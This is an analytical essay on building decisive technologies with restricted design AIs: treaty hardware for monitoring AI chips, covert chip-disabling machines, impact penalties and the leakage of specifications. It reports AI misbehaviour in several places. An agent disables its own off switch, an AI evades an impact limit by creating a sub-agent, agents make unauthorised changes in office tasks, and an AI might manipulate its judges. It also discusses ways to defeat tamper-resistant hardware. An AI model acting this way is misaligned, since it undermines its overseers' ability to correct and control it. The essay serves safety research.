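| Part | Line | Who can fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement (R) | No signatory trains a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without the others learning of it | Strategist, advised by AI researchers |
| Domain assumption (W) | No signatory has 79,000 or more capable chips outside the enclosures | Strategist, with intelligence agencies |
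| Domain assumption (W) | Inspectors can examine a random sample of enclosures | Strategist, by negotiation |
| Specification (S) | The guarantee processors count operations across all linked chips and sign the total | Engineer |
| Specification (S) | New rules take effect only with enough authorised signatures | Engineer for the mechanism, strategist for the signatories |
| Specification (S) | The hardware adds at most 5 per cent to the cost | Strategist sets the limit, engineer meets it |
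| Threat model | The opponent is a government that owns the chips and cheats in secret | Strategist |
| Threat model | The enclosure resists drilling, lasers and voltage changes up to stated strengths | Engineer for the effects, strategist for the strengths |
| Failure behaviour | Opening the enclosure erases the keys that sign reports | Engineer |
| Failure behaviour | Opening the enclosure also destroys the chip, or does not | Strategist |

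A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second performs about 1.26 × 10²² in a year, so a secret training run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 79,000 such chips for a year. If somebody invents an algorithm that gets the same abilities from a tenth of the operations, the limit on training runs should drop to 10²⁶, and about 7,900 hidden chips would be enough to break it in a year. A restricted AI that isn't allowed to think about AI design can't warn the planners of this.

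The engineer also needs to know whether the opponent will cheat secretly or openly. Petrie and Aarne argue that verification needs only an enclosure that reveals tampering, because a government that stops hiding its violations has already revealed what verification is meant to detect. Enforcement is harder, because hardware meant to stop a government that openly leaves the treaty has to disable the chip before anyone can get past the guarantee processor. They expect open defiance to involve thousands of specialists, compared with perhaps hundreds for secret cheating.

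Secret cheating on a large scale is fairly easy to catch. Suppose a government owns a million enclosed chips and tampers with 79,000 of them. If inspectors always recognise tampering, checking 56 chips at random gives them a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one tampered chip. If the seals are so poor that inspectors miss half the tampering, they need to check about 115 for the same chance. Petrie and Aarne point out that people can defeat some Cold War seals, but that it would probably be difficult to do this across a large part of a data centre without detection. Inspectors would have to treat missing chips as suspicious, since a cheat might report the tampered ones as lost.

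An opponent who wants to steal a model needs to open only one chip. Random checks of 115 chips in a million would almost certainly miss it. The same enclosure may therefore be strong enough for one purpose and far too weak for another, and only somebody who knows what opponents want can tell which purpose matters.

Standard security ratings give limited assurance. The highest of the four levels in FIPS 140, a standard for cryptographic devices, requires a device to detect a break-in and erase its secrets. Petrie and Aarne count four devices on sale at that level. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, but Petrie and Aarne think a government could probably compromise even the best current enclosures.

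Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, scores an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it takes. It calls attacks worth 20 to 24 points "high" and anything above that "beyond high". An attack scores 47 if a government spends more than six months on it (19 points), uses several kinds of expert (8), has the most closely guarded design documents (11) and builds several special machines (9). Access adds no points because the chips are the government's own. Certification against "high" attacks therefore does not show that a product can resist such a government.

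Planners would have to write their own threat model, and the most important number in it would be the cost of defeating each chip's security. At $1,000 a chip, a government could defeat the security on 79,000 chips for $79 million. At $100,000 a chip, it would pay $7.9 billion and would have to hide a much larger operation. Petrie and Aarne say that the hardware is secure enough when cheating costs more than it is worth to most actors in most circumstances, which resembles Nitze's cost test. An engineer can estimate the cost per chip, although Petrie and Aarne consider this difficult, but only a strategist can estimate what cheating is worth to a government.

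The failure behaviour involves a similar division. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that tampering should erase the secret keys, with an option to ruin the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Its design keeps this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. But if sensors gave a false alarm on one chip in a thousand each year, a fleet of a million would lose 1,000 chips a year without any tampering. Repairs are also a problem because large training runs break down often. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 chips was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Enclosures that nobody may open would therefore need spare chips inside.

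An opponent could also exploit the rules without tampering with the enclosure. If the guarantee processors apply the limit to each training run separately, a government could train a model in twenty runs of 10²⁶ operations, each continuing from the last, and every report would be accurate. Petrie and Aarne list mistakes in the rules as one of the main routes of attack, and compare cheating developers with Volkswagen, whose engineers modified cars to pass emissions tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers a related gap. In its scheme, a chip's user declares whether a workload is training or ordinary use, and inspectors must also verify that no large workload goes undeclared.

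Finally, the planners must choose how long to wait for better hardware. Building the guarantee processor into the chips gives the best protection, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the older ones in leading AI development. Fitting it to existing chips could take two to four years if that proves easy. At a 1 per cent monthly risk of catastrophe, waiting two extra years would mean a 21 per cent chance that the better hardware comes too late.

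### Who attacks the design

Somebody has to look for attacks that could defeat the device before opponents find them. In principle, a restricted AI could do some of this. Finding a laser pulse that gets through a metal mesh is a physics problem, and the AI can solve it without considering the person holding the laser. If people have given a good description of A, the set of possible attacks, the AI can search it for the most damaging one, strengthen the design, and search again.

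Designing against opponents who adapt fits poorly with Yudkowsky's nanotechnology proposal, because adversarial thinking is one kind of thinking he wants to keep such an AI from doing. His worry seems particularly apt for treaty hardware. An AI that searches for ways to defeat the devices that monitor AI chips might also be learning how to escape its own safeguards. But if the AI isn't allowed to attack its own designs, it can only build in the protections people ask for, without finding out whether they work together.

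Human specialists could attack the design instead. This is ordinary practice for chips, and Petrie and Aarne leave it to follow-up work on their proposal. It would be much harder with a molecular machine that no human could have designed, because the specialists might not understand it well enough to find its weaknesses. Developers could also publish a design and invite everybody to break it, as cryptographers do. Raspberry Pi, a maker of small computers, did this for one of its chips in 2024, and an entrant got past the chip's protections with an inexpensive laser rig. Public testing suits treaty hardware, which all sides have to trust anyway, but a device that depends on surprise can't be tested this way.

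The remaining option is a second AI that specialises in attack. It would need to understand the device about as well as the first AI, and it would think constantly about how to defeat things, so its makers would need some other way to keep it safe. They could limit it to one sealed test, show it only the design and a list of tools, and accept no output except a demonstration that a stated attack works. This seems less dangerous than a general-purpose adviser, but it is still a capable system practising what the restriction was meant to prevent.

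These searches are unlikely to suggest additions to A that nobody has considered. Kocher's attack on smart cards surprised cryptographers because they had thought about messages and keys, not about how much power the cards used. An AI told to consider every physical effect might find such an attack more easily than people would, since power use is a matter of physics. It would be much less likely to identify threats such as an engineer who takes a bribe or a government that puts a weakness into the enclosure while helping to manufacture it, so the planners would have to identify those.

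### Nearly all rivals, and stronger ones

A pivotal act has to stop nearly everyone, whereas a weapon that usually works can win a war. Intercepting 77.4 per cent of fast drones is a good result for an air defence, but a device with that chance of stopping each of five AI projects, independently, would stop all five only 28 per cent of the time. Even at 95 per cent each, the chance is 77 per cent. The failures may also have a common cause, because rivals can tell each other how to defeat the device. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, destroyed only about a tenth of them, even though its makers knew exactly which machines they wanted to break.

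Rivals might also have a stronger AI than the planners do, since theirs need not be restricted. A threat model based on what human experts can do would then be unreliable. Planners could instead define the class of opponents by physical resources, such as energy, time and access, because a cleverer opponent does not get more energy from the same power station. Cryptographers do something similar when they limit an opponent's computing time but allow any strategy within that limit. But much encryption relies on mathematical problems that are believed, but not proved, to be hard, so a stronger AI might solve them quickly. For physical devices, the guarantee depends on how well the designer knows what an opponent could do with a given amount of energy.

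The best answer to both problems is to finish before rivals can respond. The worst-case method assumes that the opponent sees the design first, but an opponent taken by surprise has to rely on existing defences, so the device needs to beat only those. They are a much smaller class than the defences an opponent could develop after seeing the design, and planners can learn a good deal about them from observation.

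Surprise would be especially powerful with machines that copy themselves. Going from one machine to a thousand trillion takes about 50 doublings, or 25 days if each takes 12 hours. Ten doublings before the end, only about a thousandth of the final number would exist. If rivals first noticed the machines then, they would have five days to understand them and respond, which takes armies in Ukraine six weeks on average. If each doubling took two days, rivals would have 20 days, which might be enough for one with a strong AI. An engineer can tell the planners the doubling time but not how soon anyone will notice the machines.

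Surprise helps only with the first attack, however. If the machines then have to prevent new chip factories for decades, the survivors can capture some of the machines, study them and test countermeasures, though only with whatever computers they have left. Planners could let the machines accept updates, but opponents could try to steal the keys that authorise them. The original specification could be less demanding if the device only had to give its owners time to develop a successor, but the planners would then have to keep a capable design AI running, and keep making strategic choices for it, for as long as opponents went on adapting.

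## Side effects that the specification does not mention

A device can do its job, with no opponent managing to interfere, and still leave the world worse off. In the Zave–Jackson formula, the specification and domain assumptions then entail the requirement, but the requirement is incomplete. Planners could add "and causes no serious harm" to the requirement, but they can only write specifications against harms that somebody has thought of.

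### What a line in the specification can exclude

Some side effects are physical and within the designer's technical field. A chip-disabling machine might overheat the batteries next to the chips and start fires. Adding "must not heat its surroundings above 60 degrees" to the specification would prevent this, and a good designer might propose it without being asked.

Other side effects are physical but fall outside the designer's field. Worn-out machines might crumble into a dust that poisons plankton. Requiring that the machines "must dissolve in seawater within a year, into substances already common there" would prevent this, and the designer could meet that requirement without knowing what plankton are. But a designer that knows only chemical bonds and circuits will not foresee the harm to plankton, so someone else has to think of it first.

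People and governments may also react to the device. People might panic when their computers stop, a government might retaliate against the country it blames, and several governments might race to copy the device. A few lines in the specification could make these reactions milder, for example by telling the machines to spare hospital computers. No line can rule them out, because people react to what they believe about the device and its owners, and the device's behaviour only partly determines those beliefs. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after Hiroshima, and no change to the American design would have removed its reasons for wanting one. "No government will retaliate" is therefore a domain assumption that only the planners can judge.

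### A refrigerant that met every demand

Among side effects that the specification does not mention, physical effects outside the designer's field seem the easiest to overlook and the easiest to fix once noticed. The history of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) shows that noticing and fixing them can still take a long time.

In 1928 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, began looking for a new refrigerant. Refrigerators of the time used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and a leak could poison a household. Midgley wanted a gas that boiled at a suitable temperature and was stable, non-toxic and non-flammable. His team chose a CFC, dichlorodifluoromethane. At a meeting of chemists in 1930 he breathed some in and blew out a candle with it, demonstrating that it was neither toxic nor flammable.

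Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* in 1974 that the stability was what made the gas dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they last for decades and drift up to the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there is strong enough to knock chlorine atoms off them, and the chlorine then destroys ozone, which shields the ground from the same light:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

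ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so a single atom can repeat the cycle and destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, larger than models had predicted. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

A requirement that the refrigerant break down in the open air within a few years would have ruled out the damage to the ozone layer, and chemists in 1930 could have understood it. But Midgley's team asked for a chemical that was stable inside a refrigerator, and nobody had a reason to set an upper limit on its stability, so CFCs also lasted in the open air. Even in the early 1970s, James Lovelock, who measured CFCs in the air, saw no conceivable hazard in them. The requirement would not have ruled out every harm. Some later refrigerants contain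 no chlorine and break down much sooner, but, weight for weight, they warm the climate more than a thousand times as much as carbon dioxide does.

A designer with perfect knowledge of chemistry would also have needed to know how much gas people would release. Refrigerators keep the gas sealed in, but by the 1970s manufacturers were putting CFCs in aerosol cans, a use that Midgley's specification did not mention. Aerosol cans release all their gas, and they had become the largest source of CFC emissions.

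In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a general dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they cannot yet foresee its harmful effects. By the time those effects are clear, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Both problems are worse with a decisive technology. Its planners may have only one full-scale use to learn from, and they will have designed its effect to be hard to undo because they want it to last.

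### Penalising impact of every sort

Since nobody can list every harm in advance, some researchers have tried to discourage large effects in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the idea this form:

total reward = r − β · d(s, b)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world after the AI acts, b is a baseline state, d measures the distance between s and b, and β is a weight. With a suitable weight, a robot crossing a room will walk round a vase, because breaking it saves only a second or two. The same robot will still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

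Their distance measure, relative reachability, counts the situations that the AI could have reached from the baseline and no longer can:

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

S is the set of all possible states, and R(s; x) is how reachable state x is from s. In the simplest version, R is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching x. Suppose a robot can stand in five places in a room with two vases. Each vase is whole or broken, so there are 5 × 4 = 20 states, all reachable while both vases are whole. If the robot breaks one vase, it can no longer reach 10 of the 20 states, so the distance is 10/20 = 0.5. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach 15, and the distance is 0.75. A cruder measure, based only on whether the robot can get back to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty for breaking the first vase, so the robot has no reason to avoid breaking the second.

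Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the AI a set of extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

total reward = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is how much the AI could still achieve on extra goal i if it took action a now and afterwards did its best. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ is the weight. For example, suppose an AI has three extra goals and two ways of doing its task:

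| Extra goal | Do nothing | Careful method | Quick method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

The careful method changes the values by 1 in total and the quick one by 14. Dividing these changes by 20, the total for doing nothing, gives 0.05 and 0.70. If the careful method earns a task reward of 1 and the quick one 1.3, the AI prefers the careful method when λ is between about 0.46 and 20, and prefers to do nothing when λ is higher.

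The extra goals do not have to relate to what people care about. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and in one of their simulated worlds five such goals were enough to stop the AI from pushing a crate into a corner where nobody could get it out. This is encouraging for planners who cannot name the harms they fear, though the simulated worlds were grids of only a few squares.

### Faults in the baseline

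The AI's behavior depends heavily on the baseline it compares the world with. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the AI has a reason to keep everything as it was. Krakovna and colleagues showed this with a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a belt towards a hungry customer. With this baseline, under both relative reachability and attainable utility, the AI took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, because eating it is irreversible.

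A second baseline is the world as it would be if the AI had never acted. This removes the AI's reason to interfere with the customer but gives it a reason to undo its own good work, which researchers call offsetting. In another simulation, the AI earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it broke. Under several of the penalties, the AI collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the AI had never acted.

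For a decisive technology, offsetting could defeat the whole plan. In the baseline, without the device, rivals go on building AI, perhaps until one of them causes a catastrophe. Every year the device holds them back therefore adds to the distance from the baseline. A device that stopped rivals only until the specification's tests ended would score better than one that kept working.

Both teams therefore compare each action with doing nothing from the AI's current situation. The AI is penalized once for each change, so it gains nothing by reversing it. But the comparison can miss delayed effects. When an AI puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still whole one step later and breaks only afterwards. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an AI disables its own off switch and incurs a penalty of 1, although a comparison with being shut down would give 250 at their settings. The learning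 version of their method failed the test of whether it would leave the switch alone. The remedy is to simulate what follows each action for some time, which requires a model of the world that stays accurate for that long. For CFCs, that would have meant decades.

Inaction can also be a poor baseline for measuring side effects. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a self-driving car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so a penalty that compares the trip with that crash would ignore coffee spilled on the way.

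Another fault of these measures, which matters when the AI is a designer, is that they track only what the AI itself can still do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. Damage to the ozone layer would hardly change what a design program could achieve, so the measure would barely count it. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, also describe how an AI can get round a limit on its own power by creating a second agent, whose actions the measure does not count. A self-directed device that people build from the AI's design raises the same problem.

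### Choosing the weight

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, warn that there may be no safe weight for the impact penalty. People could start with a weight so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. But a single reduction might take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

The risk is greater when the intended effect is enormous. Suppose a careful device earns a task reward of 1 with an impact of 0.70, nearly all of it intended. A careless device is quicker to build and earns 1.1, with an impact of 0.75. The careless device scores higher than the careful one at any weight on impact below 2, but doing nothing scores higher than both at any weight above about 1.47, so no weight leads the AI to choose the careful device.

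A fixed limit on lost performance can work where a weight fails. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues in which the AI gives priority to its task but accepts a loss of performance up to that limit to reduce side effects. If the planners allowed a loss of 0.1, the AI in this example would choose the careful device. They would have to decide how much performance to give up, which is one of the strategic judgements involved in setting a tolerance.

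### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most of these methods have been used only in small simulated worlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) attributes this to their need to observe the state of the world, which an AI in an open environment cannot do completely. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) addresses the problem by basing the attainable-utility penalty on the AI's beliefs about the world. He ranks this penalty, obedience, truthfulness and keeping the off switch working above the task reward. He proves that, with suitable weights, the AI behaves as intended in a simplified game, and that small errors in learning these goals cause only a limited chance of failure. He considers the remaining problem to be the ordinary machine-learning one of training on enough varied data. That problem is large for a new technology, because its worst effects may not appear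 in any existing data.

Research on language-model agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, has mostly measured side effects at evaluation and seldom trained agents to avoid them, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). Success at a task is a poor guide to its side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The agents made changes that the user had not authorised in 15.2 per cent of all runs and 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate for individual models ranged from 5.5 to 25.9 per cent. Many of the violations came from ambiguous requests, where the agents often guessed when they were supposed to ask. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1 per cent of successful runs still included an unauthorised change. These figures count unauthorised changes whether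 or not they caused harm.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty on agents that could grant one another favours, some of which damaged the work of an absent team. Penalising that damage reduced the share of the risky favours that did harm from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. It also reduced the rate of favours from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, so some of the safety came from the agents helping less. *RLVP* (2026) tested a more extreme case, training with a penalty and no reward for the outcome, and found that task success fell to zero in every repetition.

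### Narrow knowledge and foresight

In each of these methods, the AI calculates the penalty from its own predictions. Naiff and Goel stress this for impact measures in general, and consider the imperfection of the AI's model as important a problem as the choice of baseline. The problem is severe for a restricted AI, because an effect adds to the penalty only if the AI predicts that some quantity will differ between the world with the device and the world without it. If its model omits the quantity or does not link it to the device, the predicted difference is zero. Two designs that differ only in their effects on the ozone layer, or on relations between nuclear powers, then receive the same penalty.

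Armstrong and Levinstein measure an AI's impact by comparing the probabilities of a vast number of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, with the AI switched on and off. When the AI cannot predict a fact well, the two probabilities are close. Armstrong and Levinstein consider this an advantage, because tiny accidental influences on chaotic processes such as the weather then do not count against the AI. But the measure also fails to count a large, regular harm if the AI does not know the mechanism that causes it.

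If the AI's knowledge is limited to its own field, a penalty on impact steers it away from harm only within that field. The planners could widen its knowledge until it can foresee harm elsewhere, but that may give it the strategic model of the world that the restriction was meant to withhold. Telling it to assume the worst about everything it doesn't know does not help, because every design then receives the same maximum penalty for unknown effects.

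The dilemma is less severe for physical effects than for political ones. An AI can learn atmospheric chemistry, ocean currents and ecology while learning little about people's intentions. Where a physical effect depends on human behavior, the planners could give the AI a fixed assumption, such as that every kilogram of a chemical ever made will escape into the air. A designer with that assumption and enough chemistry might have rejected CFCs. But to foresee panic or retaliation, the AI would have to predict how people interpret events and what governments will risk.

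Better measures of impact can make this worse. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes that an AI should protect people's power to achieve their goals rather than preserve its own options. This corrects the fault that makes attainable utility preservation unsuitable for a designer, but it requires the AI to model human behavior.

### Safety analysis as a separate step

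People could leave the AI ignorant and look for side effects themselves. The AI would report facts within its field, such as what the device releases, how long each substance lasts and what it turns into. Atmospheric scientists, ecologists and diplomats would trace the consequences and add requirements to the specification. A requirement such as "must break down within two years" would tell the AI almost nothing about why they wanted it.

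This preserves the division of labour, and it handles effects on people and states better than any penalty could. Its weakness is that the analysts must ask the right question. Molina and Rowland made their discovery by asking where CFCs eventually go. Anyone could have asked that in 1930, but chemists did not work out how chlorine destroys ozone until the 1970s. Analysts could at least treat a long life in the open environment as a warning, even without knowing what harm would follow.

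A second AI could do part of the analysis. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which would predict and explain without pursuing goals, and suggests running a second copy to judge whether showing people the first one's answer might cause harm, without altering that answer. This checker would need the broad knowledge that the planners had kept from the designer, so it would need a safeguard other than restricted knowledge, as would an AI that attacks designs.

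### Deploying in stages

Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies they can still change easily. Planners could use the device on a small scale, watch, and stop if something went wrong. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, agents that received automatic reports of the errors their earlier changes had caused could keep granting favours in safer ways. The reports arrived in the next round of work, when the agents could still edit the files.

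Neither condition held for CFCs. Suppose that full use thins the ozone layer by 5 per cent, and that its thickness varies naturally from year to year with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. A trial at a hundredth of the scale would thin it by 0.05 per cent. Even if scientists knew the long-run average exactly, they would need about 6,400 years of measurements to distinguish that loss from natural variation. Stopping would not have reversed the harm quickly either. Dichlorodifluoromethane lasts about a century in the air, so roughly 60 per cent of it would remain fifty years after the last release.

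Small trials are good at revealing effects that are quick, local and proportionate to the scale of the trial. A trial meant to reveal how other states would react may provoke that reaction, since even a small trial of chip-disabling machines would alert their governments.

### Listing the permitted effects

The specification could instead list what the device may do and forbid everything else. *Task Success Is Not Enough* uses such a list to detect violations by recording every change an agent makes and subtracting those the user authorised, along with a few necessary bookkeeping changes. Whatever remains counts as damage, even if nobody foresaw it. This works because the agent acts in office software that logs every change, but nobody keeps a log of everything a device does to the world.

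Planners can apply the same idea to what leaves the device, which engineers can measure. A rule that a refrigerator may leak only substances already abundant in the air would have excluded CFCs even if nobody knew that they damage the ozone layer. Carbon dioxide, which some refrigeration plants already used, would have passed, though it needs much higher pressures and therefore heavier equipment. Such a rule also excludes many harmless materials, so planners would give up performance to protect against harms they can't identify.

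The list must still include the effect that the planners want, and it protects least against harm from that effect. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting an AI's message from its impact penalty so that the AI can be useful at all, but they warn that this does nothing to make the message safe, and a restricted AI's message is the design. If the planners permit the device to stop all AI projects above a certain size, they must also decide whether to permit the consequences, such as a stock-market crash or a government mobilising its army. The device could lead to a war even if it were sealed and released only heat.

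## What the AI learns about the world from its task

Each requirement that planners add, such as withstanding a drill or dissolving in seawater, gives the AI a clue about where the device will go and who may want to stop it. According to the third premise, an AI can meet the specification without a strategic model of the world. That premise is false if the specification contains enough clues for the AI to build such a model, no matter how little it knew at the start.

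Researchers disagree about whether strong design ability is itself a form of general, goal-directed reasoning. If it need not be, and an AI could outdo every human chemist without pursuing aims of its own, then the premise depends on how much the AI must know about people to do its job, or how much it can work out about them.

### An AI that knows matter and not minds

Yudkowsky's version of such an AI is the behaviorist genie, which may use only approved models of minds. According to Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, this restriction is meant to keep the AI from learning to manipulate its programmers, reasoning about distant superintelligences, or simulating a person in such detail that the simulation could itself suffer. It is also meant to make it harder for the AI to improve itself.

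Arbital describes two ways of building such an AI. One is an AI that can modify itself but detects when an ordinary problem is becoming a problem about minds, and then uses only the approved models. The other is an AI that runs on algorithms its makers understand and cannot improve itself, with every ability chosen and limited by hand.

The makers would need a test with no loopholes that certifies a computation is not a person, yet lets through enough computations for the AI to work. They would also need a class of human models that are safe to allow, and a reliable way to tell when the AI is trying to model a human or anything that humans have partly affected. The AI would have to keep these restrictions whenever it revised itself.

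The condition about things humans have affected is especially hard to apply to a device that people will use against other people. The temperature of a server room depends on who set the thermostat, and the strength of a wall on who paid for it. A detector that responds to every human influence would flag most of the conditions the device must work in, and a more tolerant one would let through a lot of information about people.

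If human monitors approved each new subject instead, they might have to work very fast. Arbital gives the example of an AI that tries to start modelling something human once a second, or 86,400 times a day. A monitor who spent a minute on each request could review 480 in an eight-hour shift, so the job would take 180 monitors a day.

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant give a reason to want such an AI anyway in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They imagine an AGI that designs a transport system for a new city. When people test it on invented cities, its designs look sensible and come with good arguments. This is better evidence that the designs are good if the AI has no model of its judges, because an AI with such a model may make designs look good by using what it knows about their approval. They compare this with an exam, which measures knowledge better when students have studied the subject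 than when they have studied past papers. They add that an AI with an accurate model of people is only a small change away from one that manipulates them, so an ordinary bug could do more harm.

They also admit that it is hard to put such an AI to use. Somebody must first turn a useful task into a well-specified one that does not refer to humans, and any systems that help with this must not model humans either. Under the division of labour, this is the planners' job.

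Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed something similar, called STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to make sure it reasons about nothing else. Hubinger points out that such a model could still create other models that reason about things outside its field. An AI restricted to design might well do this, because writing a program to search for designs is ordinary engineering, and that program need not have the same restriction.

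He also notes that a STEM AI could not help people align later AIs, since its safety comes from never thinking about people. It could therefore produce technology that makes advanced AI easier to build without making it safer. For example, molecular machines that can take chips apart could presumably also make better ones. This objection matters a great deal if the device falls slightly short of ending the acute risk period, but less if it succeeds.

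A commenter on the Arbital page, apparently Christiano, objects that the behaviorist genie gives up too much usefulness. The commenter would be shocked if people accepted such a large loss for the sake of safety, and thinks they would do so only if all reasonable approaches to controlling AI had failed and the world was very well coordinated or had been taken over by a very well-coordinated group. The commenter also doubts that the restriction makes the problem much easier, finding it hard to imagine an AI that people can more or less control until it starts thinking about people. In the commenter's view, a fault like that would be a sign of a deeper problem that would probably cause trouble in some other way.

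The objection about usefulness is weaker against planners who need one device than against a company that has to sell a general assistant. The planners still lose time, though, if they must build a special AI while rivals use ordinary ones. The doubt about safety is harder to answer. Yudkowsky seems to accept part of it, since in his nanotechnology proposal the builders would abandon the project, not patch the AI, if an alarm showed that the AI had begun to reason about minds. A defender can reply that as long as a badly designed AI stays ignorant, its ignorance limits what it could do, even though it does not improve the design.

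### What four lines give away

Kumar and Garrabrant observe that even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it. An engineering specification contains much more. Suppose the planners want machines that disable AI chips, and send the designer four lines of specification with no explanation. The middle column shows what a well-informed reader could infer from each line. The last column shows how many times more likely each line would be if the device were meant for sabotage than if it had a harmless use, such as inspecting or recycling electronics. The numbers are invented.

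| Line of the specification | What a reader could infer | Times likelier under sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Attach only to silicon parts larger than 600 square millimetres with stacked memory beside them | The targets are large processors, of the kind that fill AI data centres | 10 |
| Work between 15 and 45 degrees in fast-moving, filtered air | People will use the device in server rooms | 3 |
| Give off no detectable heat, dust or radio signal for 60 days, then act everywhere within an hour | Somebody would interfere if they noticed, and acting early in one place would warn the others | 50 |
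| Keep working after exposure to the solvents used to clean electronics | Somebody may try to remove it | 20 |

If the reader starts out thinking that sabotage is a thousand times less likely than a harmless use, even the most revealing line, the one about staying undetected, would raise the probability of sabotage only to about 5 per cent. The four lines together multiply the odds by 10 × 3 × 50 × 20 = 30,000, which makes sabotage 30 times likelier than a harmless use, a probability of about 97 per cent. This calculation treats the lines as independent clues, but they are not quite independent, because a device built to hide would probably also have to survive cleaning. If the line about solvents multiplies the odds by only 4 instead of 20 once the reader knows about the hiding, the probability is still about 86 per cent.

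The reader could also infer that the plan is probably worldwide, because the order to act everywhere at once suggests many sites with different owners. The choice of target suggests that the planners fear what those processors run, so an AI reader could conclude that its makers fear AI.

Planners can make each line less revealing. They can ask for a timer that can be set to any length and list chemicals and concentrations instead of "the solvents used to clean electronics". They can widen the temperature range to between −40 and 85 degrees, which hides the server room but makes the device harder to design. They can also ask for four devices when they want only one. A reader who could not tell which was real would give each a probability of 25 per cent, but the planners would have to invent three false projects as coherent as the true one. They would also have to test all four devices, because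 sending back results for only one would reveal which was real.

The threat model can also reveal that the technology has adversaries, even if it never mentions an attacker. "Still works after an hour at 400 degrees" could describe a furnace part. But a requirement to survive the worst possible combination of heat, solvent and vibration, at the worst possible moment, doesn't describe ordinary natural conditions, so the AI could conclude that something is choosing the combination. It need not conclude that a person is choosing, since bacteria evolve resistance to drugs without anybody planning it. A line about attackers with six months and several custom-built machines would settle the question, because only an organisation has those.

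All these inferences combine the specification with what the AI already knows. An AI that knew chemistry and electronics but had never heard of data centres would learn that the target has a regular structure, and that something in the surroundings detects heat and reacts to it. It would not learn who reacts, or why. This is much less than a strategic model of the world, but it could reveal to the AI that opponents exist and that its instructions leave things out. A capable AI would start to work out the rest from those facts.

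What the AI learns depends on which technology it is asked to design. Chip-disabling machines reveal that there are opponents. Treaty hardware has to measure AI training, so its designer needs some of the knowledge of AI that Yudkowsky wants to withhold. Designing a brain scanner requires deciding which details of a brain matter to thought, which is a question about minds. The planners could answer it themselves and ask the AI only for a given resolution and a list of molecules to detect, but nobody yet knows the answer. Machines that make ordinary parts inside a sealed factory would reveal the least, because only the people who install the parts would know what they are for.

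### Workers who did not know what they were making

Planners could also divide the specification among several designers so that none of them sees all four lines. The US Army divided information among workers in this way during the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. The physicist Richard Feynman describes the result in *Los Alamos From Below*. He told it from memory years later, as a series of good stories, often with himself as the hero.

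At Oak Ridge, the plant in Tennessee that separated uranium-235, most workers did not know what their product was for. They kept measuring it wrong, so the physicist Emilio Segrè went to see what they were doing. He saw them wheeling around a tank of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle the purified uranium the same way. The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and thought there was no danger because the plant would never hold that much. But water slows neutrons, which makes them so much more effective that, by Feynman's account, a hundredth as much uranium in water can start a reaction that kills the people nearby.

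Feynman went to Oak Ridge with a set of safe quantities. He found the danger worse than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had noticed large lots of boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall. A colonel wanted him to hand over the rules without explaining neutrons, but Feynman insisted that people could not follow them unless they understood them. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The engineers then redesigned the plant.

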